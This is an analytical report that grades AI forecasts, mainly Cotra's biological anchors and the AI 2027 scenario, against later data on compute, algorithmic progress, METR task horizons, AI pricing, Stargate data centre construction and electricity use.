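The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models become more impressive as fast as the optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. The AI Digest survey fits his claim about impressiveness fairly well. Its revenue results count against his claim about usefulness, because customers paid the AI companies almost twice as much as even the survey's enthusiastic respondents had predicted.

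Revenue measures usefulness better than a test score does, since people rarely keep paying for something that doesn't help them. But it includes money from companies that are still trying the systems out, and it doesn't measure how much more those companies produce by using them. Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more.

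## Two detailed AI forecasts checked part by part: biological anchors and AI 2027

Most forecasts of human-level AI give only a date, which nobody can check until it passes or the AI arrives. Two well-known forecasts also predict what will happen before then. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was too pessimistic about the input that mattered most. AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, has so far been somewhat too optimistic.

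### How biological anchors gives a date

Cotra's report, written at Open Philanthropy, forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. She treated computing power as the main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI's guide to the report. She therefore had to estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford it.

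Forecasters measure this computing in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Nobody knew how much transformative AI would need, so Cotra based several guesses, called anchors, on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and the highest was the computing done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors and combined them into one wide probability distribution.

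The second half of the model estimates what a developer can afford. Let $S(t)$ be the dollars spent on the largest training run in year $t$, $F(t)$ the FLOP a dollar buys, and $A(t)$ the efficiency of the algorithms compared with those of 2020. Their product is the "effective compute":

$$E(t) = S(t)\,F(t)\,A(t)$$

If $R$ is the computing that transformative AI would need with 2020 algorithms, the chance that someone can afford it by year $t$ is $P(R \le E(t))$, where $E(t)$ is the most computing anyone can afford by then, converted to its equivalent with 2020 algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that Cotra's best guesses put this chance at 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her overall median was 2050.

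A simpler version of the calculation shows why growth rates matter. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, puts the required increase in effective compute at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Starting from 2020, that takes about 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year and about 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. Cotra's median is later than even the slower rate implies, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once it became a noticeable share of a large economy.

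### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten attributes the 3.6 growth rate to Cotra's model, and the 10.7 comes from Epoch AI's more recent estimates. The table combines these figures with the inputs Hadshar lists.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | A wide range from the biological anchors | Unknown |
| Price of computing | Halves every 2.5 years from 2025 | Fell at close to the expected rate |
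| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2.5 years | Grew at close to the expected rate; the $1 billion is uncertain |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Epoch AI counts it as a further source of growth |
| Algorithmic progress | Computing needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years, or about 1.3-fold progress a year | About threefold a year |
| Effective compute | Grows 3.6-fold a year | Grew 10.7-fold a year |

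Measured in logarithms, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error, the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, and faster growth in raw computing accounts for the rest. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the same figure, that new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model threefold each year.

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They found that matching the 2012 program AlexNet took 44 times less computing by 2019, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a system nobody has built. Later research suggested instead that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and up to ten times faster on hard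 ones.

Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have given about 1.7-fold progress a year. Her adjustment therefore explains a bit less than a third of the error in this input, and the choice of AlexNet explains the rest. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

An error in a starting level shifts the forecast date much less than an error in a growth rate. In 2022 Cotra said that her original estimate of the price of computing was too high. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful per dollar, big companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity rather than a third. Together these corrections make computing 6 to 14 times cheaper, but at 3.6-fold growth a year they bring the date forward by two years at most. Raising algorithmic progress from 1.3-fold to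 threefold a year brings it forward by more than eight years.

The forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025 may have been optimistic, and in 2022 Cotra herself lowered her odds of it happening. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million. But the State of AI Report says that someone has since spent more than $1 billion on a single model.

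The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who expected spending to grow much more slowly, predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million. By mid-2023 this was already too low. When Hadshar put their forecasts into Cotra's model, its median moved to about 2090. Some of the tournament's forecasters used old data on computing prices, so they predicted future prices higher than buyers were already paying.

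In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050. Her main reasons for the change were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. They did not include faster growth in algorithmic efficiency.

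### One bad input, or a bad method?

Astral Codex Ten argues that the model was sound but one input made its forecast wrong. As evidence, it cites a 2025 check of Tom Davidson's later version, which also accounted for AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's version gave 2043 with his original inputs, but with Epoch AI's it gave 2030, which is close to what many forecasters now expect.

But a forecast can agree with current forecasts and still be wrong. The evidence so far shows that Cotra was too pessimistic about the growth of effective compute. It can't yet show whether her 2050 date was too pessimistic or her range for the computing needed was right, because transformative AI has not arrived. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also co-wrote AI 2027, so he has a stake in the view that it will arrive much sooner.

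*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to the method itself. A rough estimate can work well if each step is off by a factor of two, because some of the errors cancel, and five such errors typically multiply to a factor of less than five. But one wildly wrong step ruins the result, and averaging several guesses helps only if each comes from a sensible process. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* doubts that Cotra's guesses do, since nematode worms account for over 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor.

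Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. That is a good defence of the result but a weaker one of the method, because the extremes might not have cancelled.

The same critic says the model leaves out an important source of progress, which is that AI systems can now do better by using more computing while they answer a question. GPT-5 probably took at most ten times as much computing to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter replied that computing used to answer questions soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long. Alexander thinks the effect is too small to matter much across twelve orders of magnitude.

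A commenter on Astral Codex Ten has a different worry, that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, social pressure might have led her to adjust another assumption until the date sounded reasonable again. Pentagon managers had similar freedom to adjust their assumptions, though the pressure on them was towards optimism. The commenter offers no evidence that Cotra adjusted her assumptions this way, but her model involves so many judgement calls that it is hard to rule out.

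Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, made the more practical criticism that Cotra used single values instead of ranges for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. This made the model too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Ranges would have widened the forecast even if her central guesses had stayed the same.

### How AI 2027 reaches its dates

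Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 with four co-authors. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming and then more and more of its research. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person.

The dates in AI 2027 depend heavily on the task horizon measured by METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own. The forecast extends the horizon's growth to the level it estimates a "superhuman coder" would need. It then estimates how much such a system would speed up AI research, which brings later milestones closer together.

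The extrapolation depends heavily on whether each doubling takes as long as the last. Suppose the horizon must double ten more times and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes that long, the ten take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 26 months, and the extrapolated horizon becomes infinite after 40. AI 2027 says that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up.

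The scenario's dates were also not every author's best guess. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. The group chose a detailed story that readers could test, knowing that extra detail makes a story less likely to come true. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and the model he had worked on gave December 2028.

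### What "65% of the pace" means

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses the first nine months of the AI Futures Project's own forecast. It gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. If the scenario allows six months for a change that takes nine, the pace is about 0.67. The overall pace was about 0.65, equivalent to an overrun ratio of about 1.5 in time.

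| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Growth of the task horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | 0.66 or 1.04 of the predicted pace |

To turn a pace into a date, divide the time the scenario allows by the pace:

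$$\text{new date} = \text{April 2025} + \frac{\text{months allowed}}{\text{pace}}$$

AI 2027 predicts that AI will take over coding in about 21 months, at the start of 2027, and reach superintelligence in 33 months, at the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, these steps would take 32 and 51 months, which gives the dates its authors report, late 2027 and mid-2029. They then moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing and in the number of researchers to slow.

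The 65% depends on how the graders averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, which they consider less informative than predictions about what AI systems can do, so they averaged within each topic first. This gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice is reasonable, but it raises the overrun ratio from about 1.2, based on the 84% median, to 1.5.

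In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. The increase does not show that AI progress sped up, because the project had changed which predictions it counted. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench Verified, one of the clearest misses, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which were mostly on pace.

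### What the pace leaves out

The pace covers only predictions with numbers. AI 2027 also made other predictions for 2025, and its authors thought most of them were on track, such as coding agents that take instructions and make large changes on their own. But they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and its real lead was two months at most. The scenario has China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but by August 2026 the authors had seen no sign of this. OpenAI and Anthropic also had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by then in the scenario.

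More importantly, an average pace for 2025 hardly tests the rapid change that AI 2027 forecasts for 2027, which is what makes the scenario alarming. That change depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which AI 2027 calls uplift, and people still did most of that research in 2025. Progress could follow the scenario closely for the first two years and then fail to accelerate, or it could start late and then accelerate just as fast.

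Uplift was one of the worst results. Second Thoughts, a blog that examined the grading from outside, points out that uplift progressed at only 17% of the predicted pace. One of the AI 2027 authors replied that the figure was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level. In a reply on the AI Futures Project site, they explain that they wrote the scenario before METR published a randomised trial in which early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

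A made-up example shows how this lowers the pace. Suppose the authors thought AI was making research 10% faster in early 2025 and expected 22% a year later. The true figures turn out to be 2% and 12%, so uplift rose by 10 of the expected 12 points, a pace of 83%. But if the authors keep the old starting point of 10%, uplift seems to have risen by only 2 points, a pace of 17%. The original forecast was still too optimistic about the level of uplift, but 17% understates how quickly it grew.

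A reader objected that nearly all the data on uplift come from people's own impressions, which METR's trial had shown to be unreliable. The authors agreed that they badly need better estimates. The Second Thoughts discussion put the AI companies' revenue at 80% of the prediction, but the author pointed out that this figure averages revenue with company valuations, and that revenue alone was ahead of the scenario.

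The authors have been unusually open about these choices and publish their calculations, but they are grading their own forecast. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of independent validation of influential models as a weakness of the whole field, and recommend that people outside the forecasting groups test those groups' assumptions.

### How the date for an automated coder moved

The authors' dates moved later during 2025 and slightly earlier in 2026.

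| When | Forecast | Date for automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 scenario | Early 2027 |
| April 2025 | The authors' model | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland's median | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Lifland's median | Early 2030s |
| August 2026 | AI 2027 at 75% of the pace | Mid-2027 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's inputs to a simple uplift model | About spring 2028 |

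The newer forecasts also changed the target from the superhuman coder to a slightly weaker system, the "automated coder". An automated coder exists once the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The last row comes from extending the growth of coding uplift. If $u$ is how many times faster AI makes programmers now, and an automated coder corresponds to 20 times, then the number of doublings still needed is

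$$n = \log_2\!\left(\frac{20 - 1}{u - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo puts $u$ at 2 and expects $u - 1$ to double every five months. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028. His rough lower bound for $u$ is 1.04, which would move the date to spring 2030. A value of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026, would move it to autumn 2027.

Anthropic's surveys suggest much faster growth, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a median from heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate than the surveys imply, partly out of respect for colleagues who expect slower growth.

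The forecasters also built versions of their model based on revenue and on the task horizon, and were encouraged that all three gave similar dates. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for the full one, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

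Since August 2026 the forecasts have also been explicitly conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters find this more informative than guessing how governments will act. But it makes the forecasts harder to grade, because if an automated coder arrives late after a government has slowed AI development, the forecast could still have been right under its stated condition.

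### The limits of the task horizon

To measure a task horizon, METR compares how often an AI system completes tasks with how long skilled people take over them. The success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. If $k = 1$, its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so a system with a horizon of 16 hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of about four hours. A long horizon doesn't mean that the system can work unsupervised for that long, because half of its attempts at tasks of that length fail.

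In January 2026, METR replaced its first set of tasks with a version called Time Horizon 1.1. In March, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* described a correction that cut recent time horizon values by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20% cut delays a forecast date by less than six weeks.

The change of tasks matters more. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the seven systems in its data that METR had measured on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 on the new one, so a correct forecast of ten doublings on the old version would look too pessimistic against the roughly twelve measured on the new one. The estimate is rough because the sample is so small, and its 95% range runs from 1.02 to 1.39. The AI Futures Project did allow for the new version when it graded the horizon.

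A bigger problem is that the best systems now complete nearly all the tasks, so their horizons depend on a handful of the longest tasks and on the shape of the curve beyond them. METR said in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set.

AI 2027's April 2025 model implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's current tasks can't show whether that prediction comes true, because even the 50% horizon becomes unreliable at 16 hours. In a newer model by the same authors, the horizon must reach about a working year by the same date to stay on the scenario's schedule. That is about 17 times as long as three weeks, so even a perfectly measured horizon could be ahead of one model and far behind the other.

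### Seven systems out of 62

Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. He collected data on 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. Of these, 43 had an estimate of the computing used to train them and 26 had a METR task horizon, but only seven had both.

Few systems in the sample had both a computing estimate and a task horizon, because open and closed systems were missing different figures. All 35 systems with published weights (the numbers that define a trained model) had a computing estimate, but none had a task horizon. The 26 systems with a horizon were all closed, meaning their developers don't publish the weights. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no computing estimate, including every one from 2026.

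Cotra's model depends on how computing turns into ability, and this measure therefore provides seven systems for testing that relationship. A line through seven points can look smooth without showing whether more computing, better algorithms or better data caused the improvement. The AI 2027 forecasters face the same lack of data. Their best guess is that no company trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5 in 2025, but they describe their uncertainty as extremely wide.

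The audit also shows how much forecasters depend on METR, whose task horizons supplied 52 of the 71 numerical results in Costa's record. Those 52 results share the same tasks and methods, so a flaw in either could affect all of them. One researcher chose which results to include in the record, and a different selection would give different percentages. AI companies presumably know how much computing they used, so their own forecasters may be better informed.

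These gaps make small differences in pace hard to interpret. In the AI 2027 grading, the same measured horizons were 4% ahead of a typical curve from the forecast's model but 34% behind the published curve, which contained an error. Costa recommends that forecasters state which version of a test they mean, which tools the AI may use and how much computing power it may use on each task.

Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress by too much for these doubts to explain the error. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate implies 2.5-fold progress a year and its later one threefold, both far above her 1.3. The evidence that AI 2027 was too optimistic is weaker. Its authors' estimates of the pace range from 58% to 90%, depending on which predictions they include and how they average them, and METR's tasks can no longer provide the measurements that would settle the matter.

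## What AI costs to run and to build for: prices, data centres and spending plans

Cotra and the AI 2027 group forecast what AI will be able to do, but how widely people use it also depends on what it costs. "The cost of AI" can mean the price of a fixed level of ability, the cost of completing a task, or a company's total bill. Matching an old model has become much cheaper, while running the best current model has become more expensive and total spending has multiplied. A forecaster can therefore be right about one of these costs and badly wrong about another.

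### The price of a fixed level of ability

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Epoch AI took scores that well-known models had reached on six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that matched each one. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and got 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 got 53% at $0.12 per million tokens. That is roughly a 310-fold fall in price over 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the fall at 40-fold a year, apparently because it fits a line through all the prices in between.

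The fastest price falls were measured over short periods. Matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions cost $7.50 in May 2024 and $0.12 seven months later. That is a 60-fold fall, which would exceed 1,000-fold over a full year at the same pace. Epoch AI itself is unsure whether the fastest falls will last.

Prices per token can also mislead because newer models often write much longer answers. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the tokens it used, which gives the cost of running a whole benchmark. They fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

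$$\log C = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(s) + \beta_2\,t$$

$C$ is the cost of running the benchmark, $s$ is the model's score and $t$ is time in years. For a given score, the cost falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ each year. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, this factor was 5.3 for the science questions, 11.7 for competition maths and 4.7 for SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench figure is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% range runs from 0.7 to 32, so costs on that benchmark may not have fallen.

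Some of the fall probably cannot continue. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. For these models, the cost of the maths benchmark fell 4.7-fold a year. If closed models became cheaper faster because their makers accepted lower profits, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, lower profits account for a factor of about 2.5 in the 11.7-fold annual fall. Companies can't keep cutting margins for ever. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

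*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in prices across the whole market. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% range from 10% to 59%. Half of the total fall came in two months when cheap new models appeared, and the price did not fall between January and July 2026.

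Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks the scale uses. Six of them showed signs that models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it lowers the estimated fall to about 30% a year.

| What the estimate measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price per token at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
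| Lowest cost of reaching a given performance | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Price per token among economy models | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold |
| Price per token at a given capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The 13-fold estimate comes from a 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman, which Zhu cites. The figure for economy models follows from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), which found that their prices halved every 1.1 years.

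The estimates differ partly because buyers can switch to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu's index counts every listing equally, including those that hardly anyone uses. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu found that prices fell 7-fold a year when the models were counted equally and 22-fold when they were weighted by use. The sample is small, and the weighted figure could be anywhere from 5-fold to 58-fold, but it still suggests that 1.7-fold is too low for buyers who shop around.

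### Few price forecasts to grade

Few people published dated, numerical forecasts of AI prices, so there is no record like the one for solar panels. In November 2024 the investment firm a16z reported that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. It expected costs to keep falling, though perhaps more slowly. They did keep falling, but a16z gave no number for the possible slowdown.

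A forecaster who extended the tenfold trend from January 2025 to July 2026 would have expected prices to fall 32-fold. They fell 2.1-fold on Zhu's index, which would make the forecast extremely optimistic, but 47-fold at Emberson and Roodman's rate, which would make it somewhat pessimistic. The forecast's accuracy depends almost entirely on which measure the forecaster had in mind, and most casual predictions that "AI will get cheaper" do not specify one.

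Nvidia's Rubin chips offer a clearer test of cost forecasts. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) reports that they should cut the cost per token to about a tenth of the previous generation's, and that Nvidia planned to ship them in the second half of 2026. Even if costs fall that much, the companies that run the chips may not pass the full saving on to customers.

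### The cost of a completed task

A lower price per token does not guarantee a cheaper task. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens on a task, for a total of $1. If its successor costs a tenth as much per token but reasons at length and uses thirty times as many tokens, the same task costs $3.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
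| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Cost per attempt | $1 | $3 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 20% | 90% |
| Cost per completed task | $5.00 | $3.33 |

Each attempt costs three times as much, although the price per token fell tenfold. But the new model succeeds far more often. If failures are easy to spot and the user can simply try again, the expected cost of a completed task is

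$$\text{cost} = \frac{p\,n}{q}$$

where $p$ is the price per token, $n$ is the number of tokens per attempt and $q$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In this example the completed task becomes a third cheaper. If both models had succeeded equally often, it would have become three times as expensive. Checking also costs money, and where a person has to read every answer, a reliable model can be worth much more than this formula implies.

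The best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Running the best model can become more expensive even as last year's record becomes cheap to match, because the new record requires a larger model that reasons for longer.

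Direct evidence on the price of completed tasks is weaker. Zhu published a result in August 2026 but withdrew it in the November version of the paper. Zhu's main estimate is now a fall of 38% a year, with a range from a 77% fall to an 86% rise. Zhu's source counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months, so the data can't show whether a model's token use per task changed over time.

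Costs can also be compared by fixing the budget and measuring how much ability it buys. METR (2026) distinguishes this from the spending needed to reach a fixed score, which has no finite value for a model that can't reach that score. Measures of falling cost therefore leave out what may be the biggest improvement, which is that models can now do some tasks, though expensively, that they couldn't do before.

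Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on the science questions rose about half as fast when they held cost constant, but the difference was much smaller on software and maths. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, measured how long a task AI can complete for a set fraction of what a person would cost, and found that this length grew just as fast with the cap as without it. However, models complete few of the longest tasks, and probably succeed mainly on the cheap ones.

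The philosopher Toby Ord is more worried about costs. He argues that recent training methods help mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so users must keep paying for the extra tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given ability falls fast, and that Ord's data on these training methods are thin. The reply is convincing for users who are content with last year's abilities, but those who always need the newest model will keep paying for long answers, as Ord says.

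### Why OpenAI's planned bill keeps growing

Total spending has grown even where prices have fallen, because companies use far more computing. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

OpenAI's reported planned spending on computing through 2030 has risen from $600 billion to $750 billion and then to $856 billion. This 43% increase resembles the cost growth of a weapon programme, but it could also mean that OpenAI plans to buy more computing or to start using it earlier.

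Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. If we spread the up-front cost over five years and ignore interest and profit, a gigawatt costs about $8.5 billion a year. At that price, $600 billion buys about 71 gigawatt-years of computing and $856 billion buys about 101. If the planned amount of computing had stayed at 71 gigawatt-years, a gigawatt would have had to cost about $12.1 billion a year for spending to reach $856 billion.

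An earlier start could have the same effect on the total. A gigawatt that opens at the beginning of 2027 instead of 2029 will have run for four years by the end of 2030 instead of two. It adds twice as much to the bill, although OpenAI ends the decade with the same capacity.

OpenAI doesn't give gigawatts and opening dates with its spending totals, so outsiders can't adjust them for quantity, as analysts do for weapon programmes. Epoch AI's estimates for the Abilene site in Texas work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as its typical figure, so they show no sign of rising costs. But the two figures may share the same assumptions, and neither is much evidence of what sites opening in 2029 will cost. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year, so its plan probably grew mainly because it covers more capacity.

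Whether OpenAI's first forecast was optimistic depends on why its planned spending on computing rose from $600 billion to $856 billion. If OpenAI ends up paying $856 billion for the computing it expected to get for $600 billion, the forecast was optimistic about cost. If the price per unit stays the same and OpenAI buys 43% more computing, the forecast was pessimistic about quantity. If OpenAI cannot raise the money, the latest plan will prove optimistic about quantity.

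The capital budgets of the largest cloud companies are just as hard to interpret. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta announce them in dollars, and the totals include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. A larger budget therefore does not prove that computing grew in proportion, and a company can spend its whole budget even if its data centres open late.

### Stargate in Abilene

The Abilene site is the most advanced part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. Construction began in June 2024, according to Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus*. In March 2025 the developer, Crusoe, said the first two buildings would have power in the first half of that year and the other six in mid-2026. The eight buildings would then have a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

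The first phase was a few months late. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the phase received its 200 megawatts in September 2025. Epoch AI judged from a satellite image taken on 26 September that both buildings were probably in full operation.

Only two of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, were running in March 2026. Oracle, which runs the site, said that month that the rest were on schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Later that spring, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimated that four were running. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* still listed the site as under construction around August.

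By November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* described the site as operational, with 824 megawatts of IT power. IT power covers only the computers, while the promised 1.2 gigawatts probably includes cooling and other equipment, which would explain why the IT figure is about a third lower. That figure averages 103 megawatts for each of the eight buildings, close to the 100 or so in each of the first two, so all eight are probably running.

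If so, the site was finished at most about four months after mid-2026. The overrun ratio is then at most 1.3 for Crusoe's March 2025 forecast, but could be as high as 2.1 for Oracle's March 2026 statement, which had a much shorter horizon. Either way, Abilene did far better than the nuclear reactors at Vogtle, which opened about seven years late.

The forecast of quantity is harder to grade. OpenAI planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the expansion. Tom's Hardware gives several reasons, including failed financing talks and a winter storm that knocked out cooling equipment. The extra power was also about a year away, and by then OpenAI could buy newer chips and put them elsewhere.

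Microsoft has since taken on a neighbouring 900-megawatt site, which, with the original 1.2 gigawatts, would bring Abilene to the same 2.1 gigawatts. OpenAI's plan for this location was therefore too optimistic, but a forecast of how much computing capacity companies would build there may still come true. Any estimate of demand based on the dropped expansion should also take Microsoft's decision into account.

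Abilene may also make the programme look better than it is, because it is the first site to be finished. Epoch AI found no working capacity in neighbouring Shackelford County in spring 2026 and projected 2 gigawatts there for the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes another site that is under construction and expected to reach its projected capacity in late 2028. Neither forecast can be checked yet, and early success at Abilene is weak evidence about the other sites.

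Local opposition may slow the later sites. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* lists eight projects that residents or courts have contested, blocked or stopped, and cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their area. Texas also has a new moratorium on approvals, which presumably affects centres already under construction less.

### How much electricity data centres use

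Forecasts of computers' electricity use have been both too high and too low. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that half of the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Researchers at Berkeley Lab found that office, telephone and network equipment together used about 3% at the time. Even in 2023, data centres used only 4.4%. That figure leaves out home and office computers, which Huber and Mills counted, but the total would not be close to half under any reasonable definition.

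Later forecasts are easier to check because they cover roughly the same thing, all American data centres with their cooling.

| Forecast | What it projected | What researchers later estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2007 | More than 100 billion kWh in 2011 | About 70 billion kWh |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | 73 billion kWh in 2020 | 76 billion kWh already in 2018, and 176 billion in 2023 |

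The agency's forecast assumed that recent trends would continue, and was over 40% too high. Operators then made their servers and cooling much more efficient, and companies moved work from small server rooms to large shared centres. Berkeley Lab's 2016 forecast assumed that the slow growth of this period would continue, and was too low. Its forecasters had overcorrected for the earlier error, as wind power forecasters also did.

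Berkeley Lab's next report, from December 2024, projects that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity in 2028. Their share would have to grow by 9% a year from 2023 to reach the bottom of the range, and by 22% a year to reach the top. A range this wide reflects the uncertainty better than a single number would, but utilities planning new power stations may not find it very useful.

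A data centre's electricity use depends on when it opens and how heavily it runs, as well as on its announced gigawatts. A 1.2-gigawatt site that runs at 80% of its capacity all year uses 8.4 billion kilowatt-hours, about 0.2% of American consumption. If it opens six months late or runs half empty, it uses far less that year. A forecaster who adds up all the announced sites and assumes each will run at full power from its promised opening date will almost certainly overestimate electricity use.

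### Do developers get faster?

Spending on this scale makes sense only if AI is useful, and people can misjudge that too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task.

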